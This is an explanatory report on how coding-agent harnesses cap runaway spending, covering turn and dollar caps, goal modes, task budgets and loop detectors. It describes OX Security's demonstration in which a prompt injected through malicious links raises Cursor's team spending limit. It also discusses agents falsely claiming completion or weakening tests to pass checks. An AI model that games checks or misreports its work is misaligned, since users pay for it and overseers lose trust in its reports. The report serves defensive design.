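A run that reaches a cap returns an error, either `error_max_turns` or `error_max_budget_usd`. The error includes the cost, the number of turns and a session ID for resuming the run, but no final message from the agent, so the user won't get a closing report on what the agent tried, even if the prompt asked for one. The run may also end with a change half finished across several files. These are good reasons to have the agent keep notes in a file as it works.

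For a one-off call, the SDK also raises an exception after it returns the error, so a script that doesn't handle the exception will stop. Anthropic says this is intentional.

A dollar cap controls spending better than a turn cap. In the earlier cost example, 30 turns cost $11.10 without caching. If long test logs made each turn add 20,000 tokens instead of 5,000, the same 30 turns would cost $37.20. A $5 cap would end the first run after 20 turns and the second after 11. With caching, the first run could last 59 turns under the same cap.

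Claude Code's command-line program has the same two caps. According to Anthropic's *CLI reference*, they work only in print mode, where the program carries out a request and prints the result without an interactive session. In an interactive session, the user has to notice when the agent has taken too many turns or spent too much.

Spending can pass the dollar cap, so Anthropic advises leaving headroom. Claude Code checks the cap against its own estimate of the cost, which can differ from the bill. LinuxJedi's *When the docs fall short* describes a test in which a run with a one-cent cap stopped at about 8.4 cents. The writer thinks Claude Code adds up the cost after each response arrives, so the user always pays for the request that crosses the limit.

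If that is right, the overshoot depends on the size of the last request, not the cap. It was seven cents in this test, but in the cost example, the hundredth turn alone costs $2.06 without caching. If 20 subagents each have a request in progress when the cap is reached, all 20 could add to the overshoot.

The dollar cap also starts again whenever someone resumes the conversation, because Claude Code doesn't count what earlier runs spent. A script that resumes the agent each time it reaches a $5 cap has no overall spending limit. Each new $5 also buys fewer turns, because the resumed conversation includes the old history. In the uncached example, the first $5 pays for 20 turns and the second for nine.

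Anthropic suggests in its sample program that a run that reaches its turn cap be resumed with a higher limit. That makes sense if the repair was going well, but an agent stuck in a failure loop would probably spend the extra money repeating the same failure, so someone should read the last few turns first. A script that resumes runs automatically should track total spending across them and stop at a fixed amount. It can add up the cost reported with each result, but Anthropic warns that those figures may be zero after a session crashes, which would make the total too low.

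The turn count can also restart if a program sends the agent messages during a run. A message still waiting when the run reaches its turn cap starts a new count.

### Limits on subagents

Until July 2026, Claude Code's background subagents could keep running after a run had reached its dollar cap. Version 2.1.217 fixed this. Subagents' spending counts towards the cap, and once the total reaches it, Claude Code starts no more subagents and stops those still running in the background.

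The same release limited a session to 20 subagents at once by default and stopped subagents from starting subagents of their own unless the user allowed it. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.217* (2026) dates the release to 21 July. It adds that Claude should respond to reaching one of these limits by doing the work itself or asking the user to raise the setting, rather than retrying. Without that instruction, a model could treat the refusal as a temporary error and keep retrying.

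Anthropic soon relaxed some of these rules. The Operator's Brief reports that version 2.1.219 raised the permitted depth of nested subagents from one to three. In early August, the company also removed a cap of 200 subagents per session so that long sessions could keep starting new ones, according to Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026).

That was the only one of these limits that restricted the total number of subagents. An agent can now keep starting useless subagents until the money runs out, provided no more than 20 run at once, so a dollar cap matters more.

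Developers can also give a subagent its own turn cap. Anthropic explains that when the subagent reaches the cap, Claude Code returns its output marked as partial, and the main agent can resume the subagent. The subagent's model can't continue past the cap by itself, but because the main agent's model can restart it, the developer also needs a cap on the main run to limit the whole job.

### Limits on an account

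Claude subscriptions limit use over time. On Team and Enterprise plans, each member has a rolling five-hour limit and a weekly limit. Claude's coding agent shares these limits with its chat product and Cowork, so a runaway agent can also leave its user without chat. Switching models doesn't help, because the limits cover all of them.

If an administrator turns on usage credits, members can pay to continue past the allowance. Administrators can cap this spending for the organisation, a group or one member. Enterprise members can request a higher limit. If an administrator refuses, the member's request button disappears for 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise Admin API reference guide*.

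On the individual Pro and Max plans, users can change their own spending limit without anyone else's approval. When they reach it with credits left, Claude Code offers to raise or remove it immediately. This is convenient, but a user who badly wants the task finished may accept without checking whether the agent is stuck.

Continuing on credits can also make each turn more expensive. Anthropic keeps a subscriber's cache for an hour, but only for five minutes when the subscriber is paying with credits, unless they change a setting. The cache is then more likely to expire while a slow test suite is running.

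According to Cursor's *Spend limits*, older plans have a limit on on-demand usage, which is paid usage beyond what the plan includes. A newer plan, The X Subscription, has a monthly limit on additional usage, with no cap if the user leaves the limit blank.

Cursor warns that it doesn't enforce spending limits instantly. On older plans, it credits the amount over the limit, but may bill that amount later if the user raises the limit in the same billing period. Suppose the limit is $100 and usage reaches $112 before Cursor stops it. If the user then raises the limit to $150, Cursor may charge for the extra $12, which leaves $38 to spend.

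Lowering a team's spending limit doesn't necessarily lower the limit for every member. A user on Cursor's Enterprise plan may have limits set for the team, a group and the individual, and Cursor applies the highest. A manager who cuts the team limit after a surprise bill should check the individual settings too.

Another forum post, *Cursor Team Spend Limit keeps auto-increasing despite fixed setting*, reports that a fixed team spending limit rose by itself about once an hour. Cursor has a setting that adjusts the limit to the size of the team, but that would explain the increases only if the team kept growing. This is one unverified report, but checking that a limit has not changed takes little time.

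Users can't count on getting their money back. In the forum thread *Why do subagents get stuck in summary loops?*, a user says an agent used more than 100 million tokens on an endless search before they stopped it by hand. Cursor's support team reportedly refused any credit, saying that on-demand charges are non-refundable even when a bug causes them.

### Who can raise the cap: the OX Security finding

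In late 2025, a new developer at OX Security, which sells security software, used up his team's monthly Cursor budget in a few hours. OX Security's *Two Clicks to $1M* says he then found in his settings that he could raise the whole organisation's spending limit to more than $1 million, even though he wasn't an administrator. The administrator got no notification.

The incident shows that a team could believe it had a spending cap when any member could remove it. OX doesn't explain what used up the budget so quickly, so the incident isn't evidence of a stuck agent.

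OX also built a demonstration attack with two malicious links. The first put a prompt into a user's Cursor chat, opened the billing page and raised the team's spending limit, without administrator rights. The second started an endless stream of requests. OX doesn't report any real attack of this kind. But if a link and an injected prompt can change a spending limit, that setting should be moved to where the agent can't change it.

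OX says it notified Cursor on 3 December 2025 and was still waiting for a reply when it published. ITPro's *Developer accidentally spends company’s entire Cursor budget in one sitting* includes no reply from Cursor either. It does quote Amazon's cloud division, AWS, whose Bedrock service OX had criticised for having no spending cap by default. AWS said this was not a security issue, because customers can set quotas and budgets themselves.

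According to Cursor's current documentation, any team member on older Teams and Enterprise plans can change the team's limit unless an administrator turns on the setting "Only Admins Can Edit Usage Settings". On The X Subscription, only administrators can change it. The documentation doesn't mention OX, so it isn't clear whether the finding influenced the newer plan.

In OX's tests of Claude Code, OpenAI and Windsurf, non-administrators could not change team spending limits. OX also praised OpenAI's prepaid balance, because requests stop when it reaches zero.

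### Why automatic refills defeat a cap

A prepaid balance limits spending only if somebody has to decide to add more. With automatic refills, the system buys more credit whenever the balance runs low, so the run never uses it up. The size of each refill affects how often the account is charged but doesn't cap the total.

The journalist Albergotti's Codex bill, described earlier, reached $100 in a day through 20 automatic refills of $5. OX's praise for OpenAI's balance therefore applies only if automatic refills are off. Small refills may also make the spending harder to notice, because a $5 charge doesn't look alarming.

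Credit refills are safer with a separate limit on total use. The X Subscription lets users set a monthly limit. Buying credit, by hand or through Auto Top-up, doesn't raise that limit, and paid usage pauses there even if credit remains. But if a user turns on Auto Top-up and leaves the limit blank, neither an empty balance nor a monthly limit will stop the spending.

### Limits by product

The details for Claude and Cursor below come from the vendors' documentation. The other confirmed details come from OX's tests or, for Codex, from Value the Markets' *OpenAI Enhances ChatGPT Enterprise Spending Controls and Analytics*, a weak secondary source. "Unconfirmed" means that a product may still have a limit, so a buyer should check with the vendor.

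| Product and limit | Default | When the user reaches it | Can the user continue? | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent SDK: turns per run | None | The run ends with an error | Yes, by resuming | September 2026 |
| Claude Code print mode: dollars per run | None | The run ends with an error and background subagents stop | Yes, and earlier spending doesn't count | November 2026 |
| Claude Code: subagents at once | 20 | Claude can't start another | Yes, by changing a setting | July 2026 |
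| Claude Code, Team and Enterprise: five-hour and weekly allowance | On; size depends on the seat | Included usage stops until the window resets | Only with usage credits, if an administrator allows them | August 2026 |
| Claude Code, Pro and Max: spending on usage credits | Unconfirmed | Claude Code offers to raise or remove the limit | Yes | August 2026 |
| Cursor, The X Subscription: additional usage per month | No cap if left blank | Paid usage pauses, but included usage continues | By raising the limit; in a team, only an administrator can | November 2026 |
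| Cursor, older plans: on-demand usage per month | Unconfirmed | On-demand usage stops, sometimes after a delay | By raising the limit; in a team, any member can unless an administrator prevents it | November 2026 |
| Codex in ChatGPT Enterprise: weekly limit per user | Unconfirmed | An alert or a block, as the administrator chooses | After an alert, yes; after a block, unconfirmed | Unofficial, date unconfirmed |
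| OpenAI: prepaid balance | Unconfirmed | Requests stop at zero | Yes, by buying credit | Unofficial, 2025 |
| Windsurf: team-wide limits | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Only an administrator could change them in OX's test | Unofficial, 2025 |
| GitHub Copilot and VS Code | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | – |
| Gemini CLI | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | – |
| Devin | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | – |
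| Replit | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | – |

### Whether vendors added the limits because agents wouldn't stop

Anthropic's limits on subagents best support the claim that vendors adopted these limits in response to over-persistence. When Anthropic first let subagents start their own subagents, it capped the chain at five levels "to prevent runaway concurrent trees". In July, it added the limit of 20 subagents at once "so one message can't fan out unbounded background agents", according to a copy of the release notes, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.217*.

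The July change also followed a reported failure. Tech Trenches' *The Slot Machine That Codes*, an opinion piece hostile to unattended agents, describes a bug report a user filed with Anthropic on 15 June 2026. Subagents had reportedly started other subagents up to fifty levels deep, despite a setting that should have prevented this. In one session they used four million tokens, the user's whole five-hour allowance, in under five minutes. Tech Trenches says Anthropic marked the report as critical.

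The new limits arrived about five weeks later, so the bug may have prompted them, but Anthropic doesn't mention it in the release notes. Anthropic was clearly trying to prevent runaway agents. A limit of 20 agents at once restricts how far they can multiply, but it doesn't stop a single agent from repeatedly retrying a failed fix.

The evidence for the turn cap is weaker. Anthropic's sample program for fixing failing tests caps turns at 30, with the comment "Prevent runaway sessions". The comment shows what the cap is for, but not why Anthropic first added it.

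Vendors mostly describe account limits in terms of money. Cursor describes its limits as a cap on how much a customer is willing to pay. Anthropic says organisation-wide limits on usage credits ensure "predictable costs" while leaving flexibility for critical work. Value the Markets reports that IT departments had been asking OpenAI for better spending controls since it launched ChatGPT Enterprise in 2023. A stuck agent can cause an unpredictable bill, but so can many people doing useful work, as happened at Uber.

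These controls also predate the subagent problems of 2026. Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* shows that administrators could set spending limits for Claude Code by July 2025. The average cost was then $6 per developer per day, compared with about $13 in August 2026.

Anthropic's weekly limits from 2025 are harder to explain. Its current guide to costs describes the windows but gives no reason for them, and the company's original reason is unconfirmed. The limits seem more likely to be a way to ration scarce capacity or protect a flat price than a response to stuck agents. They count ordinary chat as well as coding, which would do little to catch stuck agents, and a customer with usage credits can pay to keep the same agent running.

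Tech Trenches reports that GitHub Copilot had moved to metered billing by early June 2026. It quotes a developer, Ed Andersen, who said he had lost the urge to write code since the change and described watching money leave his bank account every time he asked the model to think. GitHub's stated reason for the change is unconfirmed. Metering charges users for a failure loop without ending it, though it does give them a stronger reason to watch their agents.

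Anthropic's most recent changes to Claude Code tightened one limit and loosened another. On 6 November 2026, it changed how the /loop command, which repeats a task, works when Claude sets its own pace. The loop now ends if Claude finishes a turn without scheduling the next one. Previously, the harness would start another turn anyway. Three days later, Anthropic doubled, from 10 to 20, the number of messages that a desktop app session can send to a user's other sessions before it has to wait for the user. It gave no reason for either change.

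The defaults may also depend on who pays. On a flat subscription, Anthropic bears much of the cost of a stuck agent, and the usage allowance always applies. Customers who pay by the token bear that cost themselves, and the dollar cap is off until they set one. This could have an innocent explanation, because any default cap low enough to stop a stuck agent early would also end some long runs that customers wanted. Either way, customers who pay by the token should set a dollar cap before leaving an agent unattended.

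## Giving the agent a finish condition and a budget it can see

A turn cap or dollar cap ends a run whether or not the work is done. Other tools keep an agent working until it meets a finish condition, and some also show it how many tokens it has left. These tools can prevent an agent from stopping too early, but they can also keep a stuck agent going long after it would have stopped by itself.

### Restarting an agent until a list is done

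The simplest of these tools is a short script that keeps restarting the agent. Geoffrey Huntley, a software engineer, named the technique after Ralph Wiggum, the naive and eager boy in *The Simpsons*. The Pragmatic Engineer quotes his definition: "In its purest form, Ralph is a Bash loop" (Bash is a language for command-line scripts). The technique went viral in the last week of 2025, according to *A Brief History of Ralph* (Dex, 2026).

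Osmani (2026), in *Self-Improving Coding Agents*, describes a typical version:

1. The script starts an agent with an empty conversation and gives it an unfinished task from a list.
2. The agent writes the code, and the script or the agent runs the project's checks.
3. If the checks pass, the change goes into the project's history. The list now shows the task as done, and a log records anything worth remembering.
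4. The script starts a new agent on the next task, until the list is finished or the script reaches its maximum number of rounds.

Fresh conversations keep the prompts short and therefore cheap. Each new agent can also read the code and the log without having the old agent's reasoning in its context, much as in the restarts that worked best for Wang, Lyu and colleagues.

But the finish condition can be weak. Osmani's sample script stops when it finds a marker containing the word "COMPLETE" in the agent's output. The model writes that marker, so the run would end if the model falsely claimed the work was finished. The sample also has no maximum number of rounds, although Osmani's description includes one. If a task needs access that only a person can grant, the script could keep starting agents all night. At the earlier estimate of $5.40 for 20 turns, 50 rounds of that length would cost $270.

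Osmani suggests moving on from a task if it still fails after a set number of attempts. The script must then also stop when every remaining task has used up its attempts, or the unfinished tasks will keep it running.

The Pragmatic Engineer reports that software engineer Max Kanat-Alexander thinks such scripts may have been a temporary hack until harnesses could do the same from a single prompt. Codex gained that ability in April 2026.

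### How Codex continues towards a goal

Codex 0.128.0 added a /goal command, which Willison (2026) described in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* as OpenAI's version of the Ralph loop. OpenAI made the command generally available on 21 May, according to gihyo.jp (2026). Unlike Ralph, /goal keeps the agent in one conversation, so the harness still resends a growing history.

In what follows, a "Codex turn" is a turn in OpenAI's larger sense, which ends with the agent's closing message. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* and a reading of the source code, patleeman (2026), in *Codex /goal Implementation*, describe the process:

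1. The user types /goal and an objective. Codex saves the objective with its state, an optional token budget, and running counts of tokens and time.
2. The agent works as usual. After each tool call, the harness updates the counts.
3. The model writes a closing message. In an ordinary run, the harness would now return control to the user. With an active goal, it first checks whether to continue.
4. It continues only if the conversation is idle, no message from the user is waiting, the goal is active, and any budget still has tokens left. It doesn't continue in Plan mode, where the agent only proposes work.
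5. If the check succeeds, the harness adds a hidden prompt that repeats the objective and shows the token counts. The agent then begins another Codex turn.

patleeman's account ends by saying that each continuation needs a separate trigger, such as the user reopening the conversation. OpenAI's guide contradicts this, and so does a later reading of the code on CSDN, a Chinese developer site. Both describe a check after each Codex turn, which can lead straight into the next.

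At launch, a goal could be active, paused, complete or budget-limited. Two later readings of the code, 60ke's *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析* and Shi's *Codex Source Dive (II)*, add "blocked" and "usage-limited", which means the account has reached its usage limit. The model can use its goal tools to create a goal and mark one complete or blocked, but not to resume a paused goal or raise an existing goal's budget, so those decisions stay with the user or the harness.

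### The evidence for completion

OpenAI says a goal is complete only after a check against concrete evidence, such as test results or benchmark output. Under the hidden prompt, which 60ke reproduces, the model must treat completion as unproven, work out what the objective requires and compare this with the current code. The check must "prove completion, not merely fail to find obvious remaining work".

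This should help with premature stops, because the harness makes the agent carry on if it ends a Codex turn by describing what it plans to do next. But the requirement for evidence is still an instruction in a prompt, and none of these accounts describes the harness running the tests itself before it accepts "complete". The model that did the work also decides whether the evidence is good enough, so it can end the run by falsely claiming that the work is complete.

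The rule for reporting a blocker is stricter. According to 60ke, the prompt allows the model to mark a goal blocked only after the same obstacle appears in at least three consecutive Codex turns. This makes sense when a service is briefly down, but less so for Chen, Zhao and colleagues' read-only folder, where two more turns would add cost but no evidence.

### Useless tool calls and the optional budget

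If an automatic Codex turn contains no tool call, the harness doesn't start another until the user sends a new message. This rule is meant to avoid spending the user's money on turns in which the model only produces text. An agent that can only repeat "I need access to this folder" will therefore stop, even if it hasn't marked the goal blocked.

The rule doesn't catch an agent in a failure loop, because the agent keeps making tool calls. If a Codex agent reads the same file, reruns the same failing test and writes that it will look again, that turn contains two tool calls, so another like it can follow. 60ke describes the condition as "meaningful" activity, which sounds like a judgement of progress, but OpenAI and patleeman describe only a check for tool calls.

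If the model never marks such a goal complete or blocked and the user doesn't intervene, the remaining limits are the token budget and the account's usage limits. The budget is optional, and none of the sample goals in OpenAI's guide sets one. Even so, OpenAI's *Follow a goal* describes a goal as "a background task you don't need to monitor", which is poor advice for a goal without a budget. Albergotti's unattended Codex job cost him almost $500, although he doesn't say whether he used a goal.

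When a goal reaches its token budget, the harness marks it budget-limited and prompts the model not to start substantial new work. The model should then summarise its progress, list any blockers and suggest a next step. This is more useful than the dollar cap in Anthropic's Agent SDK, which ends a run without a closing report.

It may be less strict, though. The message is a request to finish the current Codex turn "soon", and patleeman says the harness sends it only once. Neither patleeman nor 60ke describes the harness cutting off a Codex turn that continues anyway. The budget is therefore a hard limit on starting another Codex turn, but apparently only advice within the current one.

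It also isn't clear how the budget counts the history that the harness resends. The code that 60ke quotes records input, cached input and output separately, but 60ke doesn't show how it combines them. In the earlier 100-turn example, the harness sent 26.75 million input tokens, of which only 515,000 were new. A budget of one million tokens could stop that run early or never stop it, depending on whether it counts the resent history. A user can get a rough answer by running a short goal and comparing the reported use with the log.

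### Changes since April

In the first version, reopening a conversation reactivated a paused goal, so someone who had paused a stuck agent could restart it by coming back to read what had happened. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Goal Mode* that since version 0.133.0, a paused goal stays paused until the user chooses to resume it.

The Codex desktop app has since started resuming some interrupted chats automatically. According to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), an update on 31 October added a prompt to resume a chat after the app quit or crashed. A release on 10 November made the app resume eligible chats automatically if they had been active in the past 24 hours. The notes don't mention goals, but quitting the app is no longer a safe way to stop a stuck agent, and pausing or clearing the goal first is better.

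Releasebot lists 0.170.0, from 18 November, as the latest command-line release. The release notes it has listed since 29 October include no change to goals. The detailed readings of the code are several months older, so anyone who depends on the three-turn rule or the exact budget handling should test that behavior in the installed version.

### Goal modes in other products

Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, has a goal mode that Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)* credits to Codex, but it makes several decisions differently. (Its turns are also the larger kind, ending with the agent's reply.)

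| | Codex | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that the goal is complete? | The model doing the work | A separate call to a judge model |
| Can a command have to succeed first? | The accounts above describe no such check | Yes, if the user adds one |
| Default limit | No token budget | 20 automatic continuations |
| When can the goal be marked blocked? | After three Codex turns with the same obstacle | After any turn |

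Hermes uses a separate judge to assess the agent's work, but the judge is mainly given the goal and about the last 4 kilobytes of the agent's reply. It may therefore accept a false claim in that reply that the tests passed. The judge is also the same model as the agent unless the user selects another.

Users can get stronger evidence by adding a "quality gate", a shell command that must succeed before Hermes consults the judge. If the command fails, the agent receives the error output. By default, Hermes allows three retries before pausing the goal. This is close to the attempt limit a developer might write in a prompt, except that the software counts the attempts.

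A gate's reliability depends on the command it runs. In a sample goal, Nous Research asks for the tests in one folder to pass but allows the agent to edit those tests, so an agent could meet the condition by weakening a test.

Hermes can also wait for a background process, such as a slow build, so the agent doesn't use turns checking whether it has finished. If the judge doesn't give a usable answer, Hermes carries on but still stops at the limit of 20 continuations. Resuming the goal resets that count to zero. OpenClaw has a similar mode, in which a user can resume a goal that reached its token budget.

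### Claude's task budgets

Anthropic offers developers an advisory budget that isn't tied to a goal. According to its *Task budgets*, the developer sets a total number of tokens, and Anthropic's server inserts a countdown into the conversation. The model can then pace itself and report its progress before the tokens run out. Totals below 20,000 tokens return an error.

The budget covers everything Claude does in response to one user message, however many tool calls that takes. This includes Claude's thinking, tool calls and final text, and the tool results Claude reads. The budget doesn't count text again when the harness resends it.

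In Anthropic's example, Claude has a budget of 100,000 tokens for a security audit. It uses 5,000 in the first request. In the second, it reads a 2,800-token tool result and generates 4,000 tokens. In the third, it reads a 1,200-token result and writes a 6,000-token report. The three requests use 19,000 tokens in total, leaving 81,000.

This is a reasonable measure of work but a poor measure of cost. In the earlier cost example, each turn added 5,000 tokens. Leaving aside the first prompt, a budget of 200,000 tokens would cover 40 turns, which cost $18.80 without caching or compaction. Doubling the budget to 400,000 would cover 80 turns, which cost $69.60, almost four times as much.

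Anthropic calls the budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap", because Claude may exceed it to avoid interrupting an action. For a hard cap on cost, Anthropic recommends also setting max_tokens, which limits the output of each request but not the number of requests. An agent that makes 500 short requests may never reach that limit, so the developer's harness still needs its own cap on turns or spending.

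The countdown can also restart. A new message such as "Continue." begins a new budget, although the server currently deducts older history that remains in the context. The count carries over when Anthropic's server compacts the conversation, but when the developer's own harness does it, the countdown returns to the full total unless the developer sends the remaining amount. A stuck agent could then get a full budget again every time its history became too long.

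To choose a total budget, Anthropic suggests measuring ordinary runs without a budget and starting at the 99th percentile, the amount that 99 out of 100 runs stay below. That amount may be far too high if the runs include failure loops, so it would make sense to look at the successful runs separately.

Claude Code doesn't support task budgets, so developers who want them have to build their own harness on Anthropic's Messages API. Some models, including Sonnet 5, don't support task budgets there either.

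### Whether a visible budget improves spending

Anthropic says Claude uses the countdown to set priorities and finish gracefully, but neither its documentation nor OpenAI's guides to goals compare runs with and without a countdown. The case for showing an agent its budget therefore rests mostly on what the agent could do with the information.

An agent that knows it has 30,000 tokens left can save its work and write a report, whereas a hidden limit may stop it between two edits. But the agent can't tell from the countdown whether its next attempt is likely to work. Models also tend to underestimate their own token use, so an agent may start a repair without enough tokens left to finish it.

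A visible limit might even make some runs worse. Anthropic says Claude thinks less as the budget runs down, because thinking counts towards the total. An agent that has spent most of its budget on the wrong diagnosis could therefore think less just when it needs to find a new diagnosis. An agent might also skip a long test suite to save tokens, then report that the bug is fixed.

Codex's hidden prompt shows the model its remaining tokens and warns it not to replace the objective with an easier one. This suggests that OpenAI considered the risk of false completion, but doesn't show how often it happens or whether a visible budget makes it more common. *Failure as a Process* showed that agents sometimes fabricate success, so a few false claims from agents with visible budgets would prove little without a comparison to agents without them.

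A fair test would run the same agent on the same tasks with no budget, with a hidden hard limit, and with the same hard limit plus a countdown. Comparing the last two would isolate the effect of seeing the budget. Researchers would need to count false claims of completion and unfinished work returned with tokens left, as well as solved tasks and cost. They would also need to include tasks that the agent usually solves late in a run, because stopping early would do the most harm there.

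### A vague goal and a fuller one

OpenAI's example of a weak goal is "Improve performance". Its stronger versions ask Codex to bring a checkout service's p95 latency, the time within which 95% of requests finish, below 120 milliseconds. The following goal builds on them:

> Reduce p95 latency on the checkout benchmark below 120 ms, measured as the median of three runs, with every correctness test still passing. You may edit only the checkout service. Do not change the benchmark, its data or the tests. After each experiment, record what you changed, the latency and what you learned in experiments.md. Stop after four experiments in a row without an improvement of at least 2 ms. Stop immediately if the benchmark cannot run and you cannot fix that within the checkout service. If you stop before reaching the target, keep the fastest version that passes the tests, and tell me what you tried, what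 is blocking you and what you need from me.

The two goals could lead to very different decisions in the same run:

| Situation | "Improve performance" | The fuller goal |
|---|---|---|
| Latency falls from 180 ms to 135 ms | The agent may stop here or continue indefinitely | The agent continues |
| Latency reaches 115 ms, but a correctness test fails | The agent may claim success | The goal is not complete |
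| The benchmark can't run | The agent may guess from reading the code | The agent fixes it within scope or reports the problem |
| Another service is causing the delay | The agent may edit that service | The agent reports it |
| Four experiments bring no gain | The agent may keep trying | The agent stops and reports |

OpenAI's fullest version tells Codex to use only the checkout service, the benchmark's fixtures (its test data) and related tests. "Use" could mean read or edit. If the agent may edit the test data, it can reach 120 ms by making the benchmark easier, so the goal above rules this out.

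OpenAI also tells Codex to stop when "no valid paths remain", but a limit on experiments without improvement is easier to apply. Four and 2 ms are placeholders, and the 2 ms should be larger if the benchmark's results normally vary by more than that.

A goal can also be too narrow. OpenAI says that "Fix the failing checkout test" may not leave room to fix a fault in another package that the service depends on. It prefers asking the agent to make the whole checkout test suite pass without changing how the public interface behaves. This gives the agent a choice of repairs while protecting the interface's users.

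The security company Trail of Bits reached a similar conclusion after using goals to find bugs in open-source projects. Its *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that a goal worked best as a set of specific success criteria rather than a set of instructions. In one case, the agent turned known vulnerabilities into rules for a code-searching tool. Each rule had to flag the vulnerable version of the code and ignore the corrected one, so the agent couldn't finish with a rule that flagged everything. This is practical experience rather than a controlled test, but it shows what good evidence of completion can look like.

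The fuller goal still needs a token budget, entered in the goal's budget setting and not only in its text. The harness checks that setting before it starts another Codex turn, while a number in the text is just another instruction. Trail of Bits recommends letting Codex create the goal through its own tool, which accepts both an objective and a budget. The user can ask for both in one message, then check that Codex saved the budget before leaving it to work.

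## Detecting a stuck agent during a run and intervening

A token budget ends a stuck run only after the agent has used it up. A loop detector monitors the trajectory during the run, so it can intervene earlier. Some detectors apply fixed rules, such as counting identical tool calls. Others use a second model to judge whether the agent is making progress.

### Rules that count repetition

OpenHands has a rule-based detector that is on by default. According to OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector*, it examines everything since the user's last message and looks for five patterns:

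| Pattern | Count that triggers it |
|---|---|
| The same action gives the same result | 4 |
| The same action ends in an error | 3 |
| The agent sends messages with no reply from the user and no progress | 3 |
| Two different actions alternate, each with the same result | 6 cycles |
| The conversation exceeds the context window again and again | Not stated |

The detector then marks the conversation as stuck and can halt the run. A developer can also have the harness take corrective action instead.

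Two actions match only if the tool, the content and the agent's stated reasoning are all the same. An agent that repeats a failing command but explains it differently each time could therefore escape detection. The first rule also compares results, so it could miss an agent whose test runner prints "5.48 seconds" after one run and "5.37 seconds" after the next.

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, sends a looping model a reminder before ending the run. The details are second-hand, from koda_core's *loop_guard.rs*, part of an open-source agent whose developer copied the approach. When the model makes the same call with the same arguments several times in a row, the harness adds a message telling it to "take a step back". If the model loops again, the harness ends the run. koda_core acts after five identical calls, a threshold that presumably comes from Gemini CLI.

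A code file from Google (2025) shows that Gemini CLI's detector also looks for repeated text and periodically has a model check the run. Users can turn the detector off for a session.

koda_core also claims that Claude Code and Codex have no loop detection at all. That is hard to check for Claude Code, which Rombaut left out of his study of source code because Anthropic distributes it only as a compiled program.

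OpenClaw has an extra rule that aborts the run if the agent keeps making the same call and getting the same result just after the harness has summarised a conversation that grew too long. A rule like this could have stopped the Cursor agent that reportedly reread the same 60 lines after a summary.

Exact matching misses loops in which something small changes each time. In *Gemini-3-flash fails to translate korean text to japanese text*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user describes an agent translating a wiki page. The agent found a stray Korean character in its Japanese text and retranslated the sentence, but the new version contained another.

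Detectors can also stop agents that are working normally. In *Too aggressive loop detection*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a reply calls false alarms a known issue, especially when the agent uses a browser. In another thread, *Connectivity issues abruptly break running streams of changes*, a user's agent stopped mid-task with the error "Unrecoverable agent model looping detected", and a reply says false alarms can also happen during long tasks with many changes.

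### Correcting agents during live work at Meta

*Wink*, published in February 2026, describes a model-based detector that Meta tested on the coding agents its developers use inside the editor VS Code. The researchers read hundreds of trajectories that users had marked with a "Dislike" and sorted the problems into three classes:

- Specification drift means that the agent ignores instructions or makes changes nobody requested.
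- Reasoning problems are, in this study, infinite loops. Signs include three or more similar tool calls in a row and repeated edits to one file.
- Tool call failures are cases where the agent keeps using a tool incorrectly or ignores the resulting errors.

The researchers then had a model look for these problems in about 42,800 trajectories from five weeks of ordinary use. The model found at least one problem in 29.2% of them and an infinite loop in 5.2%. The newer Claude Opus 4.5 made unrequested changes less often than Sonnet 4.5 (5.2% against 6.6%) but got stuck in loops more often (3.6% against 2.2%).

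*Wink* corrects an agent in four steps:

1. At regular intervals (every five steps in one experiment), the harness sends the trajectory so far to a second model. The agent keeps working in the meantime.
2. The second model reports whether it sees a problem, and of which class.
3. If it does, the system writes a short list of dos and don'ts. For example, it may tell an agent that keeps rereading an unchanged file to use the copy already in its conversation.
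4. The harness adds this list to the agent's conversation after the agent's next action. The user doesn't see it.

The agent never waits for the detector, so detection doesn't slow it down, but a correction can arrive late. The researchers noticed that some agents had already recovered by then.

They measured recovery in 10,554 trajectories that received at least one correction:

| Problem | Recovered, one correction | Recovered, several corrections |
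|---|---|---|
| Infinite loops | 94.3% of 963 | 73.8% of 2,414 |
| Tool call failures | 91.6% of 2,604 | 87.9% of 1,531 |
| Specification drift | 87.8% of 1,627 | 78.5% of 1,415 |
| All | 90.9% of 5,194 | 79.1% of 5,360 |

The study's headline 90% comes from the middle column, which favours the system because an agent that stays stuck is likely to receive a second correction and move to the last column. Most trajectories with loops needed several corrections, and the recovery rate across all loops was about 80%.

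"Recovered" means that a model read the agent's next 15 steps and saw clear progress and no return of the same problem. The agent may still not have solved the task. The researchers checked some of these verdicts by hand, and about 86% of the "recovered" ones they checked were right. The table can't show how many agents would have recovered without help.

Two experiments with comparison groups give better evidence. In the first, the detector flagged a problem in 18.6% of its checks when it only monitored the agent, and in 15.1% when it also corrected it. In the second, Meta turned the system on for half of its live traffic for 15 days. Tokens per session fell by 5.3%, and developers had to step in 4.2% less often. The share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%. Sessions were also 4.3% shorter, but that difference could be due to chance.

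These gains are small, partly because they are averaged over all sessions, including those that needed no correction. The experiment shows that the corrections saved some tokens and some of the developers' attention. It doesn't show whether the corrections led to more successful work, because it didn't measure whether the agents' code was correct.

### What the 39% for infinite loops means

Four members of the team labelled a random subset of the trajectories by hand to learn when corrections work. In 39% of the recovered trajectories, they judged that the agent had recovered from an infinite loop. In another 26% it had recovered after a reminder of the original task with an updated plan, in 17% after an instruction not to overdo the work, and in 17% after being given the right arguments for a tool.

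The 39% is therefore the share of recoveries that were from loops, so it doesn't measure how often looping agents recovered. Out of 100 recovered trajectories, about 39 would be recoveries from loops, whether the system had failed on five other loops or on 500.

Among the trajectories that did not recover, the most common reason was that the agent ignored the correction (37%). In 22%, the agent ended the task too early. Faults in the editor or tools accounted for 19%, difficult merge conflicts for 11%, and agents misjudging their own state for 11%.

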